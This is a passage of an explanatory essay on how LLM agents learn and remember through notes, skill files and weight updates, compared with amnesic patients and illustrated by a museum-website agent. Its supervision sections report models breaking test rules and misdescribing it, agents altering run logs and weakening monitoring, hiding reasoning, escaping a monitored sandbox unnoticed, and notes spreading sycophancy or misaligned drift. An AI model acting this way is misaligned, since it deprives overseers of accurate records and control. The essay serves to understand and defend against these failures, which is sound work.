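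With three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skill files before starting. Files written by people raised these agents' success rates by 18 to 25 percentage points, but the agents' own files lowered them by 8 to 12. Sometimes the agent never opened the file it had written. In other cases, writing the file took effort away from the task, or the file contained mistakes stated with confidence.

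This comparison is unfair to the agents in one respect, because they wrote the files before they had any experience with the task. The same problem affects *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study of the instruction files that many software projects provide for programming agents. In 138 tasks from 12 projects, agents did better with files written by the projects' developers than with files written by a model. But neither kind was significantly better than no file, and both raised costs by about 20% or more.

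The two studies are compatible if a file helps mainly when it contains something the agent couldn't easily find out. A programming agent can read the project's code, and general overviews of the code didn't help it. Consistent with this, the gain in *SkillsBench* was smaller in software engineering (12 percentage points) than in natural science (29). The museum's manager should therefore write down which sponsor's logo has to go on every page, but needn't explain how the website's folders are arranged.

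The agent must also find the right file. According to *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), skill files help less when agents have to search a large collection than when they receive the right files directly, but they still help. On a set of general computer tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 57.7% of the time without skill files and 65.5% when it could search for files and adapt them.

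None of these studies compared a person's file with one that an agent wrote after practising the same job. Agents do benefit from such lessons, at least on shorter tasks. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), an agent collected lessons from earlier attempts at email tasks in which each step depended on the one before. The lessons raised its success rate on three-step tasks from 32% to 47%. They also helped on longer tasks, but on ten-step tasks the agent almost always failed with or without them.

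An agent may also be able to improve its notes without rewriting them. In *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an agent adjust the links between notes after each use, so that notes that had been useful together became easier to find together. This step did not change the notes' content. The system answered 76% of questions about long conversations correctly, against 69% for the best rival, but its lead on a second test was only about one percentage point. It also stored and searched for notes differently from its rivals, so the links explain only part of its lead.

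### Practice that changes the weights

Updating the weights is the closest an agent comes to learning as H.D. did, because the model can then use what it has learned without having to read it. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) directly compared updating the weights with keeping raw records. They tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four environments: a software project, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The tasks within each environment had much in common, so experience with one could help with the next.

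The model made sixteen simultaneous attempts at a task. It was scored on these attempts before it could learn from them, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. Afterwards the researchers stored a record of an attempt, updated the model's weights, or did both. Their more successful training method was a form of reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat actions from better-than-average attempts.

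| What changed between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights only | 37.0% |
| Raw records only | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

The figures for records come from the best of four ways to select them, which kept only successful attempts and stopped adding more when the space was full. A second training method, which taught the model to imitate what it would have done with hindsight, left it slightly worse than no training.

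No matched experiment like this one was available when Xu, Dai and Zhang argued that an agent with fixed weights needs far more examples to handle new combinations of concepts. In this experiment, the agent with fixed weights and good records clearly beat the one that only changed its weights. That makes retraining look less urgent for a job like the museum's. It doesn't refute their theorem, because the tasks weren't designed to require new combinations of concepts, and each environment had at most 44 tasks.

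The two kinds of learning also changed the model's behaviour differently. With records to read, it stopped looking up how the apps worked, because the records showed how it had used them before. It also began to skip checks that each new task still needed. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted answers without running any queries. Adding weight updates restored much of the checking, while the model still saved time on what it had already learned.

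In one task, the model had to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people and request the money from three of them. In one attempt with records only, it asked each for $31.25 instead of $29.75. It succeeded in ten of sixteen attempts with records only, compared with all sixteen when it had both records and updated weights. It was also much more likely to read its payment requests back before finishing when it had both.

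So the records seem to have supplied facts about the environment, while training strengthened a habit of checking. This resembles the division between declarative and procedural memory, but only loosely, since training can also put facts into a model's weights. One line in the standing instructions, such as "read back every payment request before you finish", might provide some of the same benefit, but Mirtaheri and colleagues didn't test this.

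Training can also give a model a skill it lacked. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a small model never completed an email task of more than one step. After training on successful examples from a stronger model, it completed 40% of three-step tasks and 20% of five-step tasks. But the museum's agent may not have a stronger model to learn from.

The museum also does each job only once, whereas Mirtaheri and colleagues could run sixteen attempts at a task and grade them automatically. A developer would have only forty event pages to train on, with no feedback except the manager's occasional complaints.

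### What an update can damage or hide

Researchers have known since 1989 that training a neural network on one task after another can overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting (*Continual Learning Exam*, 2026). According to *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, and *TSRL* (2026), reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training a model to imitate given examples. Developers can also mix earlier experiences into later training to limit forgetting, as in *CLaaS* (2026), a system that updates a model while it is in use.

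Gains from written instructions can be lost in a similar way. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight ways of learning three unrelated tasks in a row. One method, which repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions, quickly improved its answers to finance questions but lost almost all of this gain when the model went on to biology. The only method that ended with all three tasks at or above their starting level trained the model to stay close to its own earlier answers.

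The same training method did badly when facts changed. After the researchers updated the model with three successive months of changes to Wikipedia, its score on facts that had stayed the same fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewriting the instructions worked best for adding new facts but also lowered the score on unchanged facts, though less severely. Reinforcement learning handled the changes best among the methods that update weights, but did poorly in a task where success depended largely on luck. The study used a single small model, so these rankings may not hold for larger ones.

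The most important difference for the manager is that she can read instructions. If the agent's file contains the rule "leave out photos", she can find it, ask where it came from and delete it. If the model learned to leave out photos in training, she has no line to delete and could find the mistake only by noticing the missing photos, just as someone could find a wrong step in H.D.'s routine only by watching H.D. work.

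A developer can limit the damage by putting the new learning into a small separate set of weights, as Mirtaheri and colleagues did, and leaving the original model unchanged. Removing the added weights restores the original model but also discards everything else it learned from those updates. Each update also requires a new round of evaluation and safety checks, as *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out. The museum should in any case keep the records it used for training, so that a developer can leave out a bad example and train again, although the records can't show what the model learned from them.

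### How far the learning carries

Like the patients' knowledge, an agent's lessons can be tied too closely to the examples they came from, as the failures on slightly varied puzzles showed. But if a lesson no longer states when it applies, the agent may apply it too broadly, for example by adding a ticket shop link to a free school visit.

Varied practice may have helped H.D., while agents that write lessons seem to benefit from seeing more examples at once. In the puzzle experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the model solved 43% of new puzzles when it had rewritten its lessons after every puzzle, and 59% when it had rewritten them after every 32. But mixing different kinds of task in one update produced worse lessons than updating on each kind separately. An agent should therefore probably compare many examples of one kind of task before writing a rule for it, and write separate rules for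 other kinds.

Researchers measured transfer in patients by rewording the questions, and the manager can test a skill file in a similar way. Before relying on the agent's rules for event pages, she could give it an event unlike the first forty, such as a free concert in the museum's garden with no tickets and no closing time. If the agent still adds a link to the ticket shop, the rule's missing condition should be restored, and the records of the earlier concerts should show what it was.

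## Connections between notes that are never read together

The agent can use the records of earlier concerts to find what is wrong with its rule about ticket links, but only if it reads them alongside the rule. Similarly, it has an instruction from Monday to keep the gallery plug-in off and an entry from Tuesday noting that the shop's pictures run through that plug-in. Together these mean that the shop is probably showing no pictures, but the agent has never read both in the same session.

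This looks like the strongest candidate for a fundamental failure. A search could bring the two entries together, but it seems the agent would need to suspect a connection before it had any reason to search.

### Combining pairs learned separately

Relational memory is memory for how separate things go together, such as a name and a face. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* (Rubin, Watson and colleagues, 2014) argues that the hippocampus both forms these links and lets people recombine them in new situations. If so, people with amnesia should have trouble connecting facts even when they remember each one.

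Psychologists test this with overlapping pairs. A participant might learn that an umbrella goes with a certain face, and later that the same face goes with a teapot. They then check whether she can work out that the umbrella goes with the teapot, although she has never seen them together.

In *Memory integration in humans with hippocampal lesions*, Pajkert, Finke and colleagues (2017) gave such a test to 17 healthy people and to five patients with damage to the hippocampus and nearby tissue, in most cases only on the right side. In each of four rounds, participants studied 24 pairs, waited five minutes and then answered two-choice questions, so guessing would give 50%.

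| Correct answers | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs they had studied | 76% | 85% |
| Connections between pairs | 58% | 77% |
| Connections when they got both pairs right, rounds 1 and 2 | 74% | 75% |
| Connections when they got both pairs right, rounds 3 and 4 | 61% | 81% |

Healthy people improved at making connections over the four rounds. They may have learned to expect these questions and started connecting the pairs while studying them. The patients got worse at it, although they remembered the pairs themselves just as well at the end.

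The study is small, and its patients were not severely amnesic. Lucky guesses alone would also make the patients look worse at connecting pairs they seemed to know. If people guess whenever they have forgotten a pair, they are right half the time, so luck explains about a third of the patients' correct answers and a sixth of the healthy people's.

According to the review *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, memory for the original pairs usually survives across several tasks and species, but the ability to connect them suffers. One exception comes from a study of four patients, in which those with damage limited to the hippocampus could connect pairs better than chance once they had learned the pairs as well as healthy people do.

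The review also describes two theories of when the brain connects the two pairs. It may do so while a person learns the second pair, if that brings the first to mind, or only later, when a question requires both. An agent can likewise look for related notes when it writes a new one or when it needs an answer.

### Labels that patients could learn

The pairs in these tests are arbitrary. People with amnesia do much better when they can attach something new to what they already know, as Duff, Hengst and colleagues (2006) found in *Development of shared information in communication despite hippocampal amnesia*. Four patients each played a game with a spouse or friend. Both players had the same twelve cards of abstract black figures, and a low barrier hid each player's cards from the other. The patient described the cards so that the partner could put their own cards in the same order.

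Over repeated rounds, the patients settled on short labels. One figure that looked a little like a person lying against a tree became "siesta man". The patients needed less time and fewer words with each round, and improved as fast as healthy people. They also retained the labels, in one case for two years. Yet they could not learn arbitrary pairs in a standard memory test.

However, *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) reports that the patients learned little when they had to find cards matching labels their partners had invented. A label that made sense to the partner was probably arbitrary to the patient.

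Even when patients had learned a label, they didn't reliably treat it as shared. A healthy player might say "a man having a siesta" at first and "the siesta man" afterwards, because "the" marks the figure as one that both players already know. Duff, Gupta and colleagues (2011) found in *The use of definite references signals declarative memory* that the patients did not consistently make this change.

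Other evidence on shared knowledge is mixed. *Learning and using knowledge about what other people do and don't know*, by Yoon, Duff and Brown-Schmidt, found that patients were remarkably good at learning and using what a particular partner knew. *How Do I Remember That I Know You Know That I Know?* reports an experiment that tracked patients' eyes as they listened to a partner talk about a set of objects. The patients used shared knowledge successfully when they had immediate access to it but failed badly when they did not.

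An agent should show a similar contrast, for the simpler reason that it can't use text that isn't loaded. It can still bridge some gaps with general knowledge, as the patients did with "siesta man". A model that reads the instruction to keep the gallery plug-in off could guess that an online shop might need such a plug-in, and check, but it could not guess that the museum's newsletter happens to take its pictures from the ticket page.

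Wording also affects whether an agent finds a note. Later sessions run on the same weights, so they will probably search for the words an earlier session used. But if the manager writes a note herself and calls the plug-in "the carousel", the agent may not find it. The parallel with the card game is loose, because a model that reads the manager's note will usually work out what she means.

### Imagining scenes

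People with amnesia also have trouble imagining events that never happened. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, asked five patients and ten healthy people to imagine everyday situations, such as standing in a museum or lying on a beach, and describe them in detail. On a scale of richness from 0 to 60, the patients averaged 27.5 and the healthy people 45.1. The patients mentioned fewer objects, feelings and actions, and tended to report separate images instead of one scene.

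A written reminder stayed in view, so forgetting the task does not explain this. A lack of material did not seem to be the cause either, because one patient's descriptions did not improve when the researchers gave him pictures of suitable objects, along with sounds and smells.

Still, one of the five, P01, had dense amnesia but imagined scenes as well as healthy people did. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) reports that he had lost half the volume of each hippocampus, but the remaining tissue was active in brain scans and he could still recognise some things. That may be why he succeeded, or people may be able to imagine scenes in more than one way.

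Patients' trouble combining things also depends on the task. A 2020 review by Duff and colleagues describes a test in which patients saw the word "sudden" with several possible synonyms beside it. The patients picked out fewer of the correct ones than healthy people did, although everything they needed was on the page. But in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014), patients did about as well as healthy people at working out how complex events might have gone differently, which required them to add and rearrange elements.

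In *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014) argue that these patients do not live in a disconnected present. Their evidence comes mainly from K.C., who could not describe his coming week but knew that he could change the future and not the past. He put 10 of 15 events from his life in the right order, and four of the five he misplaced were events he didn't know about. Given a choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later, he weighed the delay much as healthy people do.

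So a person can reason about time without being able to relive or imagine any event. K.C.'s timeline is weaker evidence about connecting new facts, because everything on it happened before or at the time of his accident. But it fits what one would expect of agents. A model can work out that it switched off the plug-in before it looked at the shop, without reliving Monday, as long as both dated entries are in its context window.

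The clinical findings are limited in what they can predict about agents. Some patients fail to combine information that is in front of them, apparently because the damaged tissue does more than store memories. Language models can often combine facts in their context window, so there is no reason to expect the same impairment in them. An agent misses the connection between two notes when only one of them is in its context window. How often that happens depends on how many notes it has and how it chooses which to read.

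### How often two notes meet

Suppose the agent has accumulated 1,000 notes, and the program loads 20 of them at random in each session. A particular note has a 20 in 1,000 chance of being loaded. If it is, 19 places are left for the other 999 notes. The chance that a given pair appears together is therefore

(20/1,000) × (19/999) ≈ 0.00038

or about once in 2,600 sessions. With one session every working day, that is once in ten years. If a connection depends on three notes, the agent will see all of them together about once in 146,000 sessions.

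Counting pairs gives the same result. A thousand notes form 499,500 pairs, and a session with 20 notes covers only 190 of them. The number of pairs in a session grows roughly with the square of the number of notes loaded, so a given pair appears about once in 640 sessions if the agent loads 40 notes, and once in 25 if it loads 200. If the collection doubles to 2,000 notes and the agent still loads 20, a given pair appears about once in 10,500 sessions.

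A sensible developer would select which notes to load rather than load them at random. Zhou and colleagues describe memory systems as turning the problem of continuity into one of selective retrieval. Selection can bring related notes together much more often than chance would, but every method depends on some clue that the notes belong together.

### Indexes, searches and links

The simplest improvement is an index with one line per note. For 1,000 notes, if each note takes 500 tokens and its index line takes 20, the program can load the whole index in 20,000 tokens, compared with 500,000 for the notes themselves. The agent then has an outline of every note and can open any two that seem related. But the index helps only if the agent, when writing a line, happens to include the detail that will matter later. The museum's index might contain the lines "Tickets: settings that slow the page"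 and "Shop: how to correct prices", neither of which mentions the plug-in.

Search depends on having the right query. On Tuesday the agent searched for "shop" and missed the file about tickets. Later that day it wrote an entry containing the words "gallery plug-in", and a search for those words would have found Monday's instruction. The standing instructions could require the agent to search for every component, person and date in an entry before saving it. The agent would then search even when it didn't suspect a connection.

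Something similar may happen in healthy brains without deliberate effort. Pajkert and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which people connected two pairs better when their hippocampus had been more active while they learned the second pair, presumably because that activity brought back the memory of the first.

A routine search therefore weakens the argument that an agent can't look for a relation it doesn't suspect, but only when the two notes share a name or are similar enough in meaning for the search program to match them. Suppose one note records the caretaker's remark that the cupboard under the stairs gets very hot on sunny afternoons, and another records that the ticket page is slow after three o'clock. If the museum's server is in that cupboard, the two notes belong together, but a search for one would rarely return the other. General knowledge that heat can slow servers might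 still supply the missing cue and lead a good model to search for "hot".

Links preserve a connection once someone has found it. If the agent adds a reference to the ticket file in its entry about the shop, any session that opens the entry can follow the reference to the file. A program can also link notes that mention the same thing, so an agent can follow a chain of notes even when the first and last have nothing in common.

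Logan (2026), in *Continuum Memory Architectures for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, compared a linked memory of this kind with ordinary search. In one test, the notes described people, projects and tools, and the questions required following a chain of links, for example from an employee to her project and then to its software. GPT-4o judged the answers. The linked memory won 14 times and ordinary search 5 times, with 10 ties. Elsewhere the paper mentions only one win for ordinary search, so the count is uncertain.

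The linked memory also did better on questions about what else had happened around the time of an event. It outperformed the other system on 13 of the 30 questions and did worse on one, but both systems failed on almost half. The linked memory was slower than ordinary search. It also strengthened notes after use and let others fade, so its advantage may not come from the links alone. Logan designed both the system and the tests, and did not disclose in detail how the system works. The results are therefore only modest evidence that links help.

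### Loading the whole history

If the context window is large enough to hold all the notes, the agent doesn't have to choose which to load, and every pair is present in every session. If the notes don't all fit, the agent can still compare them in stages, by dividing them into groups and loading two groups at a time until every pair of groups has been loaded together. The table shows what this would take for 1,000 notes of 500 tokens each.

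| Notes loaded per session | Sessions needed to cover every pair | Tokens read in total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,950 | 49.5 million |
| 200 | 45 | 4.5 million |
| 500 | 6 | 1.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 million |

With a large context window, comparing all the notes takes little work. Half a million tokens is about as much as the agent in *Can an LLM dream?* read in four simulated days. An agent also doesn't have to repeat the whole comparison whenever it adds a note, because each new note forms only 1,000 pairs with the old ones. Every weekend, it could compare that week's notes with the rest of the collection and store any connections as links.

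Even when two notes are both in the context window, the model still has to notice that they are related. In *TriggerBench*, GPT-4o could almost always recall a fact from a long conversation when asked, but it often failed to bring the fact up on its own. With 1,000 notes in the window, the model would have to find the related ones among almost half a million pairs without being asked about any of them. Notes also take up space that the agent may need for other things. Zhou and colleagues point out that stored memories compete with skill files for room in the context window.

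It is therefore unclear whether loading everything beats a good search. In *TriggerBench*, loading the whole conversation worked only modestly better than a standard search. Many of the tasks depended on a single earlier remark, so they are a poor measure of how well models combine several. Logan similarly complains that existing tests of memory for long conversations mostly measure recall. His own questions required combining notes, but he compared two kinds of retrieval and never gave the model the full history. Each question also gave the system a starting point, which the museum's agent didn't have on Tuesday.

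A better test would place two related facts in different sessions and then test the same model in three ways: with the passages found by search, with the whole history, and with only the two relevant notes. If the model succeeds only with the two notes, it can combine the facts but can't pick them out. To measure whether the agent notices the connection unprompted, researchers should also run each version without asking about it, for instance by giving the agent a task that will go wrong if it misses the connection.

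### What no amount of reading can fix

In one version of the museum's week, the shop's pictures run through the gallery plug-in, and in another they don't. A session that loads only the ticket file will behave the same way in both, apart from chance, so for that session the failure is unavoidable. But the notes as a whole differ between the two versions, so a session that also loads the entry about the shop can tell them apart. An agent can therefore compensate for a missed connection between two written notes, but only by doing the reading needed to bring them together.

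One objection is that the computation this takes rises steeply as notes accumulate. An agent that works for years may collect far more text than fits in any context window, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of notes. The number of larger groups grows even faster, and 1,000 notes contain about 166 million groups of three. At some point the agent can no longer compare everything and has to decide which notes might be related before it has read them together, so it will miss some connections.

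That is true, but the problem isn't particular to relying on notes, because people with healthy memories miss connections too. In the last two rounds of the experiment by Pajkert and colleagues, the healthy participants got about a fifth of the connections wrong even when they had answered correctly about both pairs. The objection shows that an agent with a very long history will never find every connection, but it doesn't show that the agent must do worse than a person.

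The smaller, fundamental part of the problem is information that never reached the notes. On Monday the agent left the backup out of its summary because nothing yet suggested that it mattered. If the museum's web company mentions on Thursday that its backups have been slowing customers' websites, a human webmaster might remember seeing a backup end on Monday, without ever having decided to remember it. The agent can make that connection only if the server log still exists, however carefully it reads its notes. A program could have saved the log automatically, along with everything else that passed through the context window, and the agent could then search it for "backup".

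## Supervising an agent through its notes

An automatically saved log can preserve what the agent left out of its notes, but someone still has to compare the two. A.V.'s mother does this kind of checking for him. She knows a good deal about his days without looking at his phone, so she can notice when his calendar is wrong.

### What A.V.'s mother adds

She supervises him mostly by text message, and he spent an average of 71 minutes a day in his messaging app, more than in any other. She also checks his calendar with him, handles important business and safety matters, and makes sure he has healthy food in the house. She trained as a health professional, and her main aim is to teach him skills that make him more independent. She leaves him alone where he manages well. She could name only two times in over a decade of driving when he had needed her help with directions.

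She knows about A.V.'s life independently of his phone. When the researchers asked him about his past, they counted an answer as correct only if she confirmed it. He could not have checked the answers himself. When he was tested on which words he had heard earlier, he said yes to 17 new words and only 7 old ones. If a stranger added an appointment to his calendar, his memory would give him little reason to doubt it.

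She also remembers previous days, so if he arrived late for work every Tuesday, she could notice the pattern, which no single calendar entry would show. And she can correct the record he acts on. He would soon forget being told about a mistake, but a corrected entry will still be there tomorrow.

The researchers didn't test how A.V. would manage without her, so it's unclear how much she contributed to his success. But the museum's manager can do the same things for the agent. She has the official timetable and her own emails, she remembers last week, and she can change the files that the agent loads.

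### Whose aims the notes serve

A.V.'s mother can assume that he is trying to get his calendar right, because he wants to be at work on time and is the first to suffer if an entry is wrong. The agent, however, is supposed to serve the museum's aims, and a wrong note mostly hurts the museum. So the manager, unlike A.V.'s mother, has to check whether the notes serve their intended purpose at all.

She can't settle this by asking the agent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, found that models often broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests. According to The Decoder, the models afterwards described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of the cases, and often presented it as permitted.

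Those tests gave the models more opportunity and reason to break rules than a page of opening hours does. Most of the museum's false notes will probably be honest mistakes, like the volunteer's unverified closing times. But a note written honestly and one written to mislead can have the same wording, so the manager needs evidence from outside the notes.

### Who wrote a note, whether it is true and whether the agent acts on it

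Who wrote a note, whether it is true, and whether the agent acts on it are separate questions. The agent wrote that the museum closes at four in winter, but the entry may still be false. An intruder could add the true statement that the shop's pictures run through the gallery plug-in. The agent may also never act on a genuine, correct note to take down the exhibition banner.

| Question | What can answer it |
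|---|---|
| Who wrote the note? | A record of its origin that the agent can't change |
| Is it true? | The timetable, the server log, a new test or a person who knows |
| Does the agent act on it? | A log of the agent's actions, or runs of copied agents with and without the note |

Cloos and colleagues used the last method when they deleted a false belief from an agent's notes. This method is more reliable than asking the agent which notes influenced it.

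An agent may act without permission even when the note it relies on is true. Suppose a volunteer correctly mentions that the brewery likes the concert page. The agent writes "Brewery happy with concert page", and a later session publishes the page. The volunteer had no authority to approve that, but the note omits that he was the source. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) describes a test for this problem. The test keeps the claim and the later task the same, changes only who made the claim, and checks whether the limits on the claim's use survive when the agent rewrites its notes.

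Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, blame such confusion on storing everything as undifferentiated text. Their system stores raw evidence, search cues and claims separately, and treats a claim as a fact only if evidence supports it. It outperformed other memory systems on two existing tests, especially on questions that required tracking sources. The manager can get part of this benefit by having the agent copy the original sentence from an email beside the conclusion it drew.

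### Records that the agent can't alter

An intruder can forge any label in the notes, so it is better for the program that saves an entry to record its origin. The program can record which session wrote the note, when, and which emails and web pages that session had loaded. It can store this record where the agent can read it but not change it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes systems that also use digital signatures to link each action to the person who authorised it. This works only if the agent can't access the secret key that produces the signatures.

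The log of the agent's actions needs the same protection. According to the Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of their work. In these cases, the agents' written reasoning still showed what they were doing.

Developers can make a log tamper-evident, which *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) defines as letting people detect later changes, deletions and gaps. A common way to do this is to give each record a fingerprint that depends on the record before it:

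fingerprint of record n = h(text of record n, fingerprint of record n − 1)

Here h is a function that turns any text into a short string, and in practice nobody can find a different text that gives the same string. If someone changes Monday's record, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. The chain doesn't prevent the change, but a manager who has kept a copy of Friday's fingerprint somewhere else can detect it by recomputing the chain and comparing the new Friday fingerprint with the copy.

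It also can't show that a record was correct when it was written, and it doesn't protect against someone who controls the logging program itself. *Janus* (2026), which describes one such system, acknowledges this second weakness. Outside witnesses who sign the fingerprints can help with it.

Ordinary faults can damage a log too. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* describes a system whose log lost almost 10% of records without warning when two programs wrote to it at the same time, and 31% when eight did. This could happen at a museum where several agents share a log, but may never happen at one with a single agent.

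The program should also record events as they happen instead of reconstructing them at the end of the job.

### What reading the notes can't reveal

In one respect, the agent's notes are more informative than A.V.'s calendar. A.V. also learns by practice, and his calendar doesn't show what he has learned that way. An agent with fixed weights can carry Monday's experience into Tuesday only through text it loads or changes it has made elsewhere, such as to the website, so a manager with access to both can see everything that passes between sessions.

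But she can't see how the model will respond to it, because that depends on the weights. Suppose training has given the model a slight tendency to tell people what they want to hear. That tendency existed before the agent's first note, so the notes may never mention it. She can't find it by reading the weights either, just as she couldn't read what a model had learned from further training.

The agent may also have reasons it never writes down. AI developers often have one model monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes while working on a problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had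 expected.

According to 凤凰网, AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the hardest problems earlier models had solved. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they have difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words.

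AISI has no figures on how often models do this without being told to, so these results show only that models can do it. Even so, the museum's agent could weigh several reasons for switching off a plug-in and write none of them down. Such reasoning is lost when the session ends, which limits long plans. But a later session with the same weights and notes may reach the same conclusion, so a motive can persist without ever appearing in the files.

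Watching only the agent's actions doesn't fully solve the problem. In another AISI test, researchers told models to break out of a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so an agent is easier to supervise when it needs many steps to do harm.

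Finally, a note may be visible to the manager but hard to understand. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, wrote that AISI had found Astra's reasoning "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret", as The Stack reported, though he thought it too early to call this a trend. He was describing reasoning, but the same could happen to notes. An entry such as "Shop: usual fix, mind the Friday thing" might be clear to a later session that has the other files but useless to the manager. She can ask a colleague or a different model what someone reading the note is supposed to do. If they can't answer, the agent should rewrite it. This test can catch unclear notes, but not a note that has an obvious meaning for people and a different one for the agent.

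### How notes can change an agent's alignment

An AI system's alignment is how closely it pursues the aims its developers and users intend. Developers usually test this before they release a model, but Herd argues that memory can change the model's alignment afterwards, even if the weights stay the same.

Herd's argument starts from the fact that people apply their values through their beliefs. A child who learns that meat comes from killed animals may become a vegetarian without caring any more about animals than before. Similarly, an agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that "people" includes some AI systems and save this conclusion. It would then act quite differently. He thinks developers would ideally prevent such learning, but he sees no neat way to separate it from the learning that makes an agent useful.

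The museum's agent could drift in a more ordinary way. Suppose it writes in March that the manager prefers short updates, in April that she doesn't want to hear about small faults, and in May that a failed backup is a small fault if the next one succeeds. Each note is a reasonable reading of what she said. By June the agent no longer reports failed backups, although its instruction to report problems hasn't changed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that such gradual drift can produce no detectable anomaly at any single step. It cites simulations in which behaviour diverged substantially after about 1,000 interactions, but treats this as a very rough estimate.

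Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* gives another reason to expect bad goals to spread. A goal that reaches far beyond the current task gives a model a reason to influence later sessions, which most passing ideas don't, so it is more likely to end up in the notes even if it arises very rarely. Tests before release may miss this because the notes don't exist yet and it isn't practical to simulate a history as long as the real one.

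Herd's evidence in 2025 was largely anecdotal, and Redwood Research called the risk speculative because it knew of no clear example. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) now provides some experimental evidence. After a programming agent collected strategies from its own earlier work, it refused 45% fewer harmful requests, and the share of such requests that it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although nobody had tampered with its memory. This result comes from one agent using a 2025 model, so the size of the effect may differ in current models, but it confirms that notes can weaken behaviour that training put in place.

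Because the weights are fixed, such a change is also reversible. Without its notes, the agent behaves as it did on its first day. Redwood Research suggests having the agent's actions reviewed by a copy of the model that hasn't read the notes and so can't have been changed by them. But the copy lacks context. It might see nothing wrong with publishing the concert page, because it wouldn't know that the brewery had to approve it.

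### Sycophancy that outlasts the conversation

A model is sycophantic if it agrees with a user when it should not. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sycophancy persists through an agent's notes. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user made a doubtful claim during a short chat. The researchers then deleted the conversation, kept any notes the agent had written, and asked three neutral questions in a new chat.

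In one task, the user insists that people should never throw belongings away and recommends a method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent writes in its profile of the user that he prefers this method. In a later chat, he asks for a decluttering guide for clients, and the agent tells them to catalogue and keep every item.

Across sixteen models and two programs for running them, later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and in 35.6% of runs where it had not. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by stating an opinion as fact. In 25.0%, it left out that the claim came from the user.

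The difference between 68.1% and 35.6% may exaggerate the effect of the notes, because an agent is probably more likely to save a claim it already finds convincing. Comparing runs of the same task reduces the gap only from 32.5 to 28 percentage points. *PersistBench* (2026), an earlier test that supplied half of the claims, avoids this problem by asking the same questions with memory on and off. Switching memory off greatly reduced sycophancy but left a failure rate of about 30%, so the notes add to a tendency the models have without them.

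Newer models failed much less often. With one of the two programs, GPT-5.5 failed 71% of the time and GPT-6 Sol failed 15% of the time. But even the newest models tested failed 2.4 times as often when they had saved the claim.

Mao and colleagues also tried to repair the damage in one model, MiniMax-M3. The table shows the results with one of the programs when the later questions were on the same subject as the claim.

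| Correction between the two chats | Later answers relied on the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 36.3% |
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% |
| The user tells the agent to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% |

These differences look small because the model had saved the claim in only about a quarter of runs. It failed about 30% of the time when it had saved nothing, so correcting the notes removed almost all the harm they had added. Strongly instructing the model beforehand not to save such claims worked about as well as correcting them later.

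Treating every note as unverified produced the lowest rate of reliance on bad claims, but the experiment didn't measure whether agents still relied on good ones. The museum's agent has to do that too. If it doubted the instruction to wait for the brewery's approval, it might publish the page without it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents ignore, limit, update or use a note as the situation requires.

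### Checking 20 notes out of 400

Suppose that the agent now has 400 notes, of which 8 are false. The manager picks 20 at random and checks each one against the evidence. The chance that she misses all 8 is

(380/400) × (379/399) × … × (373/393) ≈ 0.66

Each false note has its own fraction, which is the chance that it is among the 380 notes she didn't pick. She therefore finds at least one false note about a third of the time.

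If she finds none, she has learned very little. Even if 50 of the notes were false, a sample of 20 would miss all of them about 6% of the time. For a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 8, she would have to check 100 notes. These figures assume that she recognises every false note she checks. If she recognises only half, her chance of finding at least one of the 8 with 20 checks falls to 18%.

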